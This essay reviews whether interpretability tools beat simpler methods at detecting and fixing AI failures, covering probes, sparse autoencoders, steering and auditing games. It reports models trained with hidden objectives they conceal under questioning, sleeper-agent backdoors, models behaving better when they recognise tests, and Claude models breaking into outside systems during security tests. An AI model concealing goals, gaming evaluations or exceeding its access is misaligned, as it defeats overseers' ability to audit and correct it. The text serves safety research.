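# Do interpretability tools beat simpler methods at finding and fixing failures in AI models?

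## Casper's 2023 criticism, the replies, and what a fair comparison needs

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, turns its input into its output. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network until its outputs are right, but engineers cannot simply read those numbers to see what the network has learned. When a model gives biased answers, helps with something dangerous, or behaves well only during tests, its developers want to find the fault and fix it. They can look inside the network for the cause, but they can also test the model on thousands of inputs, or train the fault away without learning what caused it. Researchers disagree about how often looking inside works better.

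An interpretability tool is a method that reads or changes a model's internal state to explain or predict what the model does. A baseline is the simpler method that the tool has to beat on the same task. It might be prompting (just asking the model), red-teaming (attacking it with hostile inputs), fine-tuning (a further, shorter round of training) or a plain classifier that sorts the model's text. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods use its weights or internal state.

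Most white-box tools read activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and word position. Activations hold a great deal of information about the computation, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that people can't interpret the raw numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one labelled property, such as whether a request is harmful. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a few active "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that a person can say what each feature stands for. Researchers can also steer a model by adding a vector to its activations to change its behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron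 Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that SAEs, probes and steering vectors all need either a trained dictionary or labelled examples.

### An engineer's standard

In 2023 Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, published a twelve-part series of essays on interpretability from an engineer's point of view. In the third, a general critique of the field, he pointed out that practitioners hardly used interpretability tools, although one database already listed 5,199 papers on the subject and he had himself helped survey more than 300 works on the insides of networks. He blamed this mostly on evaluation. Researchers had not agreed on what a good explanation was, and they could not check an explanation against the truth without knowing how the network really worked. Casper proposed judging an interpretation by what people can do with it.

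Most of Casper's complaints follow from that. He thought too many researchers evaluated their work by intuition, saying what their results seemed to mean without testing whether they were right. Some had even made this a formal criterion. Yang and colleagues proposed in 2019 to score explanations partly on "persuadability", roughly how satisfying a person finds them, and Elhage and colleagues in 2022 judged a technique by how easily people could form hypotheses about what a neuron does. Forming a hypothesis easily doesn't show that it is correct. Casper also worried that choosing methods whose results are easy to grasp would favor methods that suit simple mechanisms, when the failures that matter most for safety are unlikely to be simple. Showing only the best examples does similar harm, because it rewards a tool for its best case when a safety tool has to work well on average or in the worst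 case.

Reporting numerical results does not fix this problem. Researchers often train a method to minimise some quantity, then cite how well it minimises that quantity as evidence that the method works. Casper called this testing on the training proxy. He acknowledged a related fault in his own 2021 paper, which judged ways of grouping neurons by proxy measures alone. Because each research team designs its own test, it can also choose one that favours its tool.

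To avoid picking easy targets, he took every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2021, the largest AI conference, with "interpretability" in its title. There were four:

- Kong and Chaudhuri measured how strongly single training images influence a type of generative network. One of their checks confirmed that an image counts as influential on itself. They used two small standard image sets and no rival method.
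- Arenas and colleagues designed a logical language for describing models and timed it on decision trees. Casper granted that their aim was theoretical, but he agreed with the conference reviewer who could not imagine anybody using it.
- Pan and colleagues made a vision model faster and declared its heat maps of important image regions "obviously" better than those of other methods, on the strength of looking at them.
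- Ismail and colleagues did measure the quality of their heat maps, but on something close to what they had trained for, and against a random baseline only.

None of the four papers tied its method to a practical use. But four papers is a small sample, and a title search misses papers that use the word "explanation" instead. The check also predates the language models used in most later comparisons. It is a useful illustration of the complaint, but weaker evidence of how widely it applied.

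Casper illustrates a better procedure with a neuron in an image classifier. A researcher generates a picture that strongly excites the neuron, and the picture looks like dogs. This suggests the hypothesis that the neuron detects dogs. The researcher then runs real photographs through the network and finds that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other things. Casper doesn't consider this enough, since a neuron can correlate with dogs while doing something more complicated. Finally, the researcher removes the neuron. The network can no longer classify dogs, including dogs in pictures unlike its training data, but does everything else as well as before. The hypothesis is now a finding, because the researcher has used it to correctly predict the effect of changing the network.

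Casper named three kinds of task that would count as useful. A tool might help people predict how a model will handle inputs unlike its training data, for example by exposing a hidden trigger. It might guide an edit that changes the model's behaviour as intended. Or it might let engineers replace all or part of the network with something simpler reverse-engineered from it, such as a short program or a decision tree.

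The essay also criticises how the field works. Many tools had run only on tiny networks doing toy tasks, where an engineer could often have used a simpler kind of model in the first place. Much of the work took enormous amounts of expert labour, whereas an efficient tool would have machines generate explanations and people screen them. Researchers also mostly studied tools one at a time. Casper contrasted this with image recognition in the 2010s, where the gains came from combining many separate improvements.

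The dog example leaves out fine-tuning, though, which an engineer could have used to make the network stop recognizing dogs without any theory of neurons. Casper argues more clearly elsewhere in the series that interpretability should have to compete with such methods. His second essay includes a parable about two researchers trying to repair a racially biased classifier, and its moral is that a difficult, interesting method should not be held to a lower standard than an easy one. The sixth essay is about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's inner workings. In it, Casper lists useful results from papers outside that branch of the field and asks readers how impressed they would have been if mechanistic researchers had achieved them. In forecasts he published in 2024, he named the competing methods that a fair test should include, among them fine-tuning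 and adversarial attacks.

### The trojan benchmark

Casper and colleagues also built the sort of test he wanted. They planted 12 trojans in an image-classifying network. A network with a trojan behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the picture, then gives a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. The researchers knew the triggers, so they could tell when a tool had found one. Checking the network's mistakes on ordinary data will not expose a trigger, because it need not occur in any existing test set. Casper expected the worst real faults to be hard to find for the same reason.

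All nine tools tested did feature synthesis, using the network's internals to generate pictures that would strongly activate some part of it or push it towards a given answer. Human participants looked at the pictures and tried to identify the trigger in a multiple-choice test. Three of the four versions of feature visualisation did poorly, as did TABOR, a method designed for finding trojans. The two best methods were robust feature-level adversaries and SNAFUE, but even with these, people chose the right answer less than half the time on average, and guessing alone would have produced some right answers. Combining the output of all nine tools worked better than using any single one.

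These results compare only feature-synthesis methods. Casper left out most other interpretability tools because they analyse how a network handles examples one already has, so they cannot reveal a trigger that none of the examples contains. That is a fair reason, but the resulting ranking shows only which synthesis methods do better and that all of them needed much improvement, not whether any of them beats a few patient people sticking patches onto photographs by hand. Both winning methods also came out of research on adversarial attacks, which use inputs built to fool a network, so they don't belong only to interpretability. Casper held that "interpretability" is not a very useful word for an engineer, and that such tools are interchangeable with anything else that helps to describe or debug a model.

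### Five tiers, and a bet

By 2024 Casper was sorting safety-minded interpretability research into five tiers of rigour:

1. Pontification, in which researchers offer an interpretation and treat it as established.
2. Basic science, in which they derive a prediction from it, usually a simple one, and the prediction holds.
3. Toy demonstrations, in which they do a useful kind of task, but on a small or hand-picked case, or one chosen because the tool happens to work there.
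4. Useful engineering, in which the tool does a useful task competitively with other machine-learning techniques, or does one that they cannot.
5. Net safety benefit, in which the tool also reduces risk by more than it speeds up the building of more capable systems.

Casper thought more and more good work was appearing in the third tier. Marks and colleagues had used SAE features to find and reduce a gender bias in a small language model, without the labels a debugger would normally need to know what to look for. Anthropic had released a version of Claude steered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Casper found this impressive but wished the company had demonstrated removing something harmful instead.

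Casper thought only one study had reached the fourth tier, and barely. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and taught them to expert players, who learned something useful for their games. Casper could not easily see another way to get that result. But the researchers were teaching people what a good system knew, not looking for faults in it, so the study provides little evidence about finding and fixing failures.

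Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had meanwhile opened a public forecasting market on whether, within a year, somebody would use SAEs or a similar technique on a practical task and beat the baselines. The market stood at 63% when Casper wrote, and he thought that too low. His own forecasts for the next SAE paper from DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic were more mixed. He gave a 60% chance that the researchers would find and repair a harmful behaviour represented in the SAE's training data, and do so competitively with fine-tuning and unlearning (training a model to forget). He gave 15% for a behaviour absent from that data, and 20% for matching standard attack methods at finding new attacks. He added that all his numbers would have been much higher if he had not required a fair comparison with baselines. Earlier that year he had listed ten things that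 Anthropic's next SAE paper might do, and it did the three he had rated most likely and none of the seven harder ones.

### Three replies

Among those who replied, Nanda's own team conceded the most. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that they had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work directly on safety problems. They now tie each project to a proxy task, a task with a measurable result that stands in for the real goal, and ask whether success on that task would change their minds about progress. They also recommend "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something new only after those have failed.

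Their account of how they reached this position could serve as a case study for Casper's essay. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by the training proxy, which was how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations using few features. Looking back, they felt the first six months had taught them little about whether SAEs were a good idea. They learned far more once they tested SAEs on specific tasks. For instance, they had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

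The team did not conclude that looking inside models is useless, and its favourite counter-example is strong. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector associated with that recognition, misbehaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. The steering vector, one of the simplest white-box tools, had partly repaired a broken black-box measurement. In a talk the same month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue for simple methods tied to concrete safety goals. By Casper's standard, the next question is how much rewriting the tests to look more like real use would have achieved.

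Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction, but its main argument is about the baselines. The most natural black-box way to catch a model misbehaving is to read what it writes, including the step-by-step reasoning it produces before an answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less revealing than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. If so, a comparison made today understates the value of white-box tools, because a tool that loses to reading the model's reasoning this year could win in two years without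 having improved.

Lindsey adds that most contests leave out one kind of work, which is explaining why a model acted as it did. Anthropic had to do this after Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The explanation often depends on what the model was representing when it acted, and reading its internals can supply evidence that the transcript lacks. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model's activations suggested it believed it was being evaluated, although its text did not mention an evaluation.

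This is a good argument for wanting white-box monitors, but a weaker one for trusting those that exist, because one method getting worse doesn't make another more accurate. Lindsey's team seems to take this into account. It now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, a timeline consistent with Casper's criticism.

Christopher Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford, objects to the standard itself. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he argues that a field which builds things still needs theories of them. Epidemiologists need genetics, he writes, and structural engineers need models of wind, even if a given theory offers little while it is new. He has watched neural networks go from a supposed dead end to the centre of AI, so he is reluctant to dismiss whole areas of research. A critic of DeepMind's pragmatic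 turn similarly argued that nobody could have asked Newton or Darwin to say in advance what their theories would be good for.

Potts also disputes Casper's account of what interpretability has achieved. His examples include a record-setting image classifier that Zeiler and Fergus developed in 2013 using a method for visualising what a network responds to. Another is the discovery of "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue patterns seen earlier in the text, which led to better designs for a rival type of network. Potts had made this kind of argument to Casper before. In an exchange that Casper described in 2024, Potts proposed a fine-tuning method that edits a model's internal representations as an example of tier-four work. Casper was not persuaded, because interpretability had inspired the method but had not supplied a specific finding about a mechanism. The same doubt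 applies to much of Potts's list. He also counts free-form study of how networks behave as interpretability, a definition that covers much of what Casper would treat as a baseline to compare interpretability against. Most of his examples also improved models' performance, which is different from finding out what is wrong with them.

Potts is as critical as Casper of interpretability's contribution to safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals played no part. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams of people and AIs attacking it from outside. He would also invest seriously in interpretability,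 for when outside testing starts to fail.

### What counts as a fair fight

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the choice of baseline. A developer has the weights, the training data and the means to fine-tune, so a tool meant for developers should be compared with all the simpler methods a developer could use. An outside auditor with only chat access cannot use a white-box tool, so for that auditor the useful comparison is between kinds of access. Both sides of a comparison also need similar effort. If one side gets a trained dictionary and a month of expert attention while the other gets an afternoon of prompting, we learn little about the tool from a win. In a well-known 2025 study, an SAE-based classifier did worse than a plain probe on the same activations. Both methods read the model's internals, so the result doesn't show that black-box methods are better.

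Another difficulty is that planted flaws can differ from those that arise in ordinary training. Researchers know in advance what a tool should find only when they have planted the flaw, which is why Casper's group used trojans and why, in 2025, Anthropic had one team train a model with a secret defect and four other teams hunt for it. Casper argued that finding a trojan and finding a deceptive model are very similar technical problems, though not identical. But people who plant a flaw choose it, train it in over a short period and usually keep it narrow. GPT-4o's flattery came from ordinary training and appeared in many kinds of conversation. A tool that is good at detecting traces of deliberate, recent training might have missed it.

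An interpretability tool may not need to beat simpler methods to be useful. Casper's fourth tier requires a result that is competitive or unique, but he also wanted a toolbox of methods, and in his own benchmark the methods did best when pooled. Potts, too, would use activations mainly to strengthen behavioural testing. On this view, the important measure is uplift, which is how much better the same investigators do with the tool than without it. Comparing the methods' separate scores can't show this, because two methods that each find 40% of the faults may find the same 40% or, together, as much as 80%.

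## Detecting and correcting failures that are already known

Any advantage of interpretability tools over simpler methods is easiest to measure when engineers already know what is going wrong. Suppose a chatbot sometimes helps people write scams. Its engineers can train a classifier on conversations with and without the fault. They can also just instruct the model to stop. An interpretability tool improves on these methods only if it is more accurate, cheaper, or more reliable on conversations unlike the examples. Simple methods are strongest when the fault is already known, so a tool that loses to them here might still help find unknown faults.

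### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAEs make better probes. A plain probe usually uses logistic regression, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. The main experiments used Google's Gemma 2 9B, where an activation has about 3,500 numbers and a plain probe can use all of them. For an SAE probe, the researchers first ran the activation through an SAE with between 16,000 and a million features. They then kept the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples, and trained logistic regression on those alone.

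They had good reason to expect this to help. When examples are few or unreliable, a plain probe can easily find a meaningless combination of its 3,500 numbers that happens to fit them. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features is less likely to do this. But an SAE rewrites the activation imperfectly, so some information never reaches the probe.

The team collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether ChatGPT wrote a passage. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

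Their main test, called the "quiver of arrows", imitated a practitioner choosing among five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. The practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and only then measures it on separate test data. The researchers repeated this with SAE probes among the options and checked whether the test score rose, which directly measures the uplift from adding them. Choosing on validation data also guards against lucky wins, which anyone who tries dozens of SAEs and reports the one with the best test score will find.

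With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers expected this, so they moved on to four harder conditions:

- Scarce data, with as few as two training examples.
- Class imbalance, with positives making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data.
- Label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
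- Covariate shift, where the test texts differ in kind from the training texts, for example by naming cartoon characters instead of historical figures.

Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance, although the practitioner chose them for as many as 40 datasets. Validation data is unreliable under label noise and covariate shift, so the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those conditions. The SAE probe did no better under label noise and often did worse on the eight datasets with covariate shift. One SAE feature detected the English phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but it didn't respond to the French phrase at all, and its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test prompts into French.

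The same researchers had at first reached the opposite conclusion. In early work on about 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, they won on roughly 40% of datasets. The researchers recommended SAE probes as a useful addition to the toolkit. They also noted that with little data, SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses, which a count of wins doesn't show. As they expanded the project and put more work into the baselines, one promising result after another disappeared.

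The clearest case concerns how much of the text each probe could use. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the plain probe used for comparison still had only the last word position. They then built a plain probe that learns how much weight to give each position and combines them. The SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%, which showed that most of the apparent gain had come from using more of the text.

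SAEs seemed more useful for finding mistakes in the data. One feature separated human from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops, because the ChatGPT passages were more likely to end in one. Another feature responded to ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, including many that the dataset labels as correct. When three language models voted on 1,000 of its sentences, their votes contradicted a quarter of the labels. In both cases the researchers later used logistic regression to find the same problem. The grammar feature still classified sentences with apparently wrong labels far better than a plain probe did. This is encouraging, but it is one feature on one dataset, and the answers used for scoring came from language models.

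Google DeepMind's team got much the same result in the tests that helped turn it away from SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing probes for harmful requests on unfamiliar prompts and on jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. The plain probe scored 0.999 on this new material. SAE probes with about 20 features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the new prompts, and training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs did help the team notice that its harmless examples included questions while its harmful ones were all instructions. Removing that difference probably improved the plain probe too, so the comparison may slightly understate what SAEs contributed.

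The two studies aren't fully independent, since they share two authors and both rely mainly on the same layer of Gemma 2 9B and SAEs from the same collection. A reader of the first study objected that using one layer for every task favours plain probes, which can combine many weak signals if a concept is clearer at another layer. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that even a perfect dictionary of the model's concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage. The results count against using SAEs to classify known concepts, but not against reading activations, since the plain probes also read activations and performed very well.

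### Probes against models that read the transcript

An engineer can monitor a deployed chatbot with a probe or with a black-box alternative, a second language model that reads the conversation and judges it. The probe needs far less computation because, as *GateWatch* (2026) explains, the chatbot has already computed the activations while answering. A logistic regression probe on an activation of 3,500 numbers needs about 3,500 multiplications per word, while a monitoring model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion, over two million times as many. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also often detect trouble earlier than text classifiers.

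Probes can also be more accurate. In a preliminary experiment, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) compared activation probes with general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on recognising harmful prompts. The probes beat these much larger models, as well as small "guard" models built for the task. But the probes were trained on labelled examples, whereas the general-purpose models worked from a written instruction. Those models also date from 2024 and are well behind the ones a developer could use as a monitor today. A current model might well be more accurate than the probes, but few developers would pay to run one on every message. They could instead run a probe on every message and send only the suspicious conversations to the more expensive model.

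The experiment also doesn't test the case where activations should help most, which is the one that worries Lindsey, when a model's reasoning is unwritten. The task is to recognise harmful prompts, so all the evidence is in the text and available to both kinds of monitor.

Developers may want to run many monitors at once, each for a different problem. *GateWatch* describes a monitor built as a circuit of simple yes-or-no conditions, so an engineer can see why it raised an alarm, which is hard with an ordinary probe. In one comparison it reached 95.49% accuracy, against 89.44% for an SAE probe, so an SAE was again the weaker choice, this time against another method meant to be readable. A stress test ran 1,000 of these monitors alongside a single model.

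A high score on a test set doesn't guarantee that a monitor will be useful, though. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 may still not be identifying malicious content. It may have learned a shortcut, like the full stops in the ChatGPT data. False alarms are also a problem when failures are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real case, even if it catches every harmful request. Developers would therefore learn more from comparing monitors at a realistic false-alarm rate than from small differences in AUC.

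### Correcting the behaviour

White-box tools face tougher competition when the task is to change a model's behavior, because an engineer can often simply prompt the model to behave differently. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two sizes of Gemma 2. Each method had to make the model work a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model gave each answer three separate grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, doing what the user asked, and reading fluently. A zero on any of the three made the overall score zero. This matters because a strong enough steering vector can make a model mention almost anything while ruining the rest of its answer.

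Prompting averaged about 0.89 and the best fine-tuning method about 0.74. Steering with SAE features averaged about 0.17, even though the concepts came from descriptions of the SAE's own features. A much simpler steering vector, the difference between average activations with and without the concept, scored somewhat higher, at about 0.24. The team, which included Potts, also introduced its own steering method, related to the fine-tuning method he had proposed to Casper. The new method scored about 0.54, well above SAE steering but well below prompting, which anyone with chat access can do.

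The same benchmark also tested detection, where the methods ranked differently. The simple difference of averages scored an AUC of about 0.94, slightly ahead of prompting, while SAE features scored about 0.70. Choosing the SAE feature using labelled examples instead of its written description improved detection greatly, but not steering. Poor descriptions therefore explain much of the SAE's weakness at detection, but not at steering.

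*AxBench* mostly measures how well a method can add a concept to a model's answers, which is an imperfect proxy for removing a fault. Its main scores also don't reflect that a user can try to argue a model out of its prompted instructions, but not out of a vector that the developer adds to its activations. Still, an engineer should try a prompt first, and anyone proposing a steering method for a known fault should report how well a prompt did.

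Steering a model against a direction that reveals a fault does not necessarily remove the fault. Anthropic researchers had shown that simple probes can catch "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they see a hidden trigger. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a probe direction from the same six questions as that earlier work and used it to steer 16 models with such backdoors. It worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone worried about a hidden backdoor would not know the trigger. *Ghost Hunt* also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a correction can look safer than it is.

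SAEs have done better at correction when good labels are hard to get. The strongest early example is SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Casper placed its gender-bias result in his third tier. They trained a classifier on the activations of a language model with only 70 million parameters to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could fit the labels by detecting either profession or gender. On a balanced test set it identified the profession only about 62% of the time, because it had largely learned to detect gender.

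The researchers then traced which SAE features influenced the classifier's answers. A person read examples of what activated each feature and marked the features that seemed to be about gender, which the researchers then switched off. Accuracy rose to about 88%. Retraining the classifier with those features still off raised accuracy to about 93%, matching a classifier trained on balanced data. Switching off random features had no effect. A rival method that sorts texts using a list of named concepts reached about 83%. The researchers also tried switching off neurons instead of SAE features, but accuracy reached only about 75%, even when they used the balanced labels to choose the neurons.

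SHIFT beat its baselines even though some of them used more information. But the person reading the features had to recognise gender as the unwanted signal, and an engineer who suspected gender could also have deleted names, pronouns and other gendered words from the biographies before training. That black-box fix would be the natural baseline to add in a rerun. Kantamneni and colleagues count SHIFT among several promising results that each examine a single case, with baselines of varying rigour. In another of these, when labelled data was scarce, switching off SAE features worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns used to search text). Smith and colleagues regard that task as rather contrived, and they cite a less favourable study by Farrell and colleagues on making a model forget hazardous knowledge.

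### Back to single neurons

If labels are the main constraint, the least demanding white-box tool might be one that needs no training, such as the network's own neurons. Researchers had largely moved on from neurons to SAEs and other methods, partly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap argue that it helps to look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a password-cracking tool and to a question about a Gospel, and each time it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

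The second part of Shone and Dunlap's study tests neurons on safety tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picks neurons for a concept, using the passages that activate them most, automatically written descriptions, and a readout of what they add to the output. These neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword or similarity search does, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An engineer who already has labels should therefore train a classifier, while one who has just thought of a new problem could start with neurons right away.

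For steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods, but after *AxBench*, matching other steering methods is a fairly low bar.

The neurons also helped check a correction made by simpler means. After unlearning, developers can test whether a model still answers questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge with something like a backdoor, without removing it. These models could have passed a black-box test because they now gave wrong answers, even though they retained much of the knowledge.

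The same approach helped an auditor find behaviours introduced by fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original and looked for the neurons responsible for the new behaviour. Some of their test models had backdoors, others had become broadly malicious after narrow training, and others had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The auditor did not have to guess which prompt would expose the fault, but needed the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

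## Finding hidden behaviours planted in test models

When nobody knows what is wrong with a model, engineers can't train a classifier on labelled examples of the problem or write a prompt that forbids it, so they have to search for it. Interpretability researchers have often expected their tools to help most here, because a model's activations might contain evidence of a problem that doesn't appear in its answers. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a known flaw, called a model organism, and ask investigators who haven't been told about the flaw to find it.

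### Anthropic's auditing game

The best-known example is the game Anthropic ran in 2025, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Its scores contain errors, so a chatbot could learn to chase high scores at its users' expense. The researchers set out to plant this behaviour in a chatbot as a general objective.

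Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented articles, memos and paper abstracts describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish, and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and held out the other 5. The model exploited the held-out errors too, as well as new ones described in a news article in its prompt. This is good evidence that it had learned a general objective rather than 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained the model to keep the objective secret when questioned.

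Four teams then investigated. Two made their key discoveries with prefilling, in which the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE team | Weights, training data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 |
| Second SAE team | Weights, training data, SAEs | SAE features and prefilling | 31 |
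| Team without SAEs | Weights, training data | Prefilling, then a keyword search | 10 |
| Outside team | Chat access only | Did not find the objective | More than 70 |

The three successful teams all succeeded by finding the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts in the pretraining data they received. The fastest was a single researcher, who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which SAE features became active. After checking nearly 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to text about reward-model errors, and the training examples for that feature included the invented documents. The team without SAEs prefilled the model's answers with the opening of a private note about what not to mention. Among hundreds of samples, it noticed references to reward models and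 to an Oxford study. A keyword search for these terms leads straight to the documents, and the team was already planning one when a repeated fictional name led it to one of the documents.

The gap between 1.5 hours with SAEs and ten hours without them is weaker evidence for SAEs than it appears, because the 1.5 hours is the time of the quickest person in a larger group. There was originally only one SAE team, and the organisers split it in two after its New York member solved the game before most of the Californian members were awake. The rest of that group took three times as many hours as the team without SAEs.

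The training data seems to have mattered more than the SAEs. The team without SAEs had the model's weights but in practice only prompted the model, as the outside team did. The most obvious difference between them was that the first team could search the data, although their members also had different backgrounds. No team had SAEs without the data, so we can't tell from the game whether SAEs would have been enough on their own.

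After the game, Marks and colleagues studied eight techniques, already knowing the answer. One was semantic search, in which a small, separate language model ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. When they searched for the New York researcher's sentence, one of the invented documents ranked 20th. Semantic search doesn't use the model under investigation, so the winning SAE may have served largely as a more compute-intensive way to search the documents.

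SAEs succeeded in some cases where semantic search failed. When the query was a conversation in which the model simply put chocolate in a recipe, semantic search usually missed the documents because the conversation didn't mention AI, but the SAE feature could still become active. Two reward-model features were also active at more than 90% of the positions where the model was about to begin an answer, although the researchers only thought of looking there after noticing one of these features.

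Black-box techniques had some success too. When the researchers asked the model to continue ordinary text about "the assistant", outside the usual chat format, 11.4% of the samples revealed key information. Adding random noise to the activations, a white-box technique, revealed it less than 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues concluded that interpretability could in principle add real value to audits, but that they would need more blind trials to know whether it does in practice.

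In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues published *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, which rebuilt the test model using Llama 3.3 70B. The technique that had worked in 11.4% of samples almost never worked on the rebuilt model. An off-the-shelf SAE, trained without the invented documents, had a feature that became active when the model exploited several different errors, for example by adding needless decimals or film recommendations. It was also active on chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers did not run an auditing game, so they don't know whether an investigator would have understood what the feature meant.

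### Describing activations in words

Investigators need to work out what an SAE feature means, and the SAE may not have a feature for the concept they need. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, the agents could win using an SAE trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in ordinary English, and tested them on the same model. They work as follows:

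1. The researchers run some text through the model and copy its activation at one word position in one layer.
2. A second model, the verbaliser, receives the activation in place of a word and writes a description of it.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the original list of numbers.
4. Training improves both models together. The reconstructor learns to make its numbers closer to the original, and the verbaliser earns a reward for descriptions that let it do so.

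Training minimises the average squared distance, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt activation *ĥ*. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 is therefore no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Before the main training, both models train on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which raises the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. The finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

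A description can score well without being true or even readable. The two models could in theory invent a private code, but this seems unlikely, because the reconstructor did almost as well when the researchers paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French. False statements are a bigger problem. The verbaliser is usually right about the general subject but often invents details, such as a quotation that isn't in the text. The researchers therefore trust broad themes, especially ones that recur at several word positions, more than specific claims.

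Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran the auditing test with an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it didn't know about the original game. Without access to the training data, agents with the new tool found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is the best evidence from the game that reading a model's internals can reveal something investigators would otherwise miss. However, a developer relying on a single run would still have at least an 85% chance of missing the problem.

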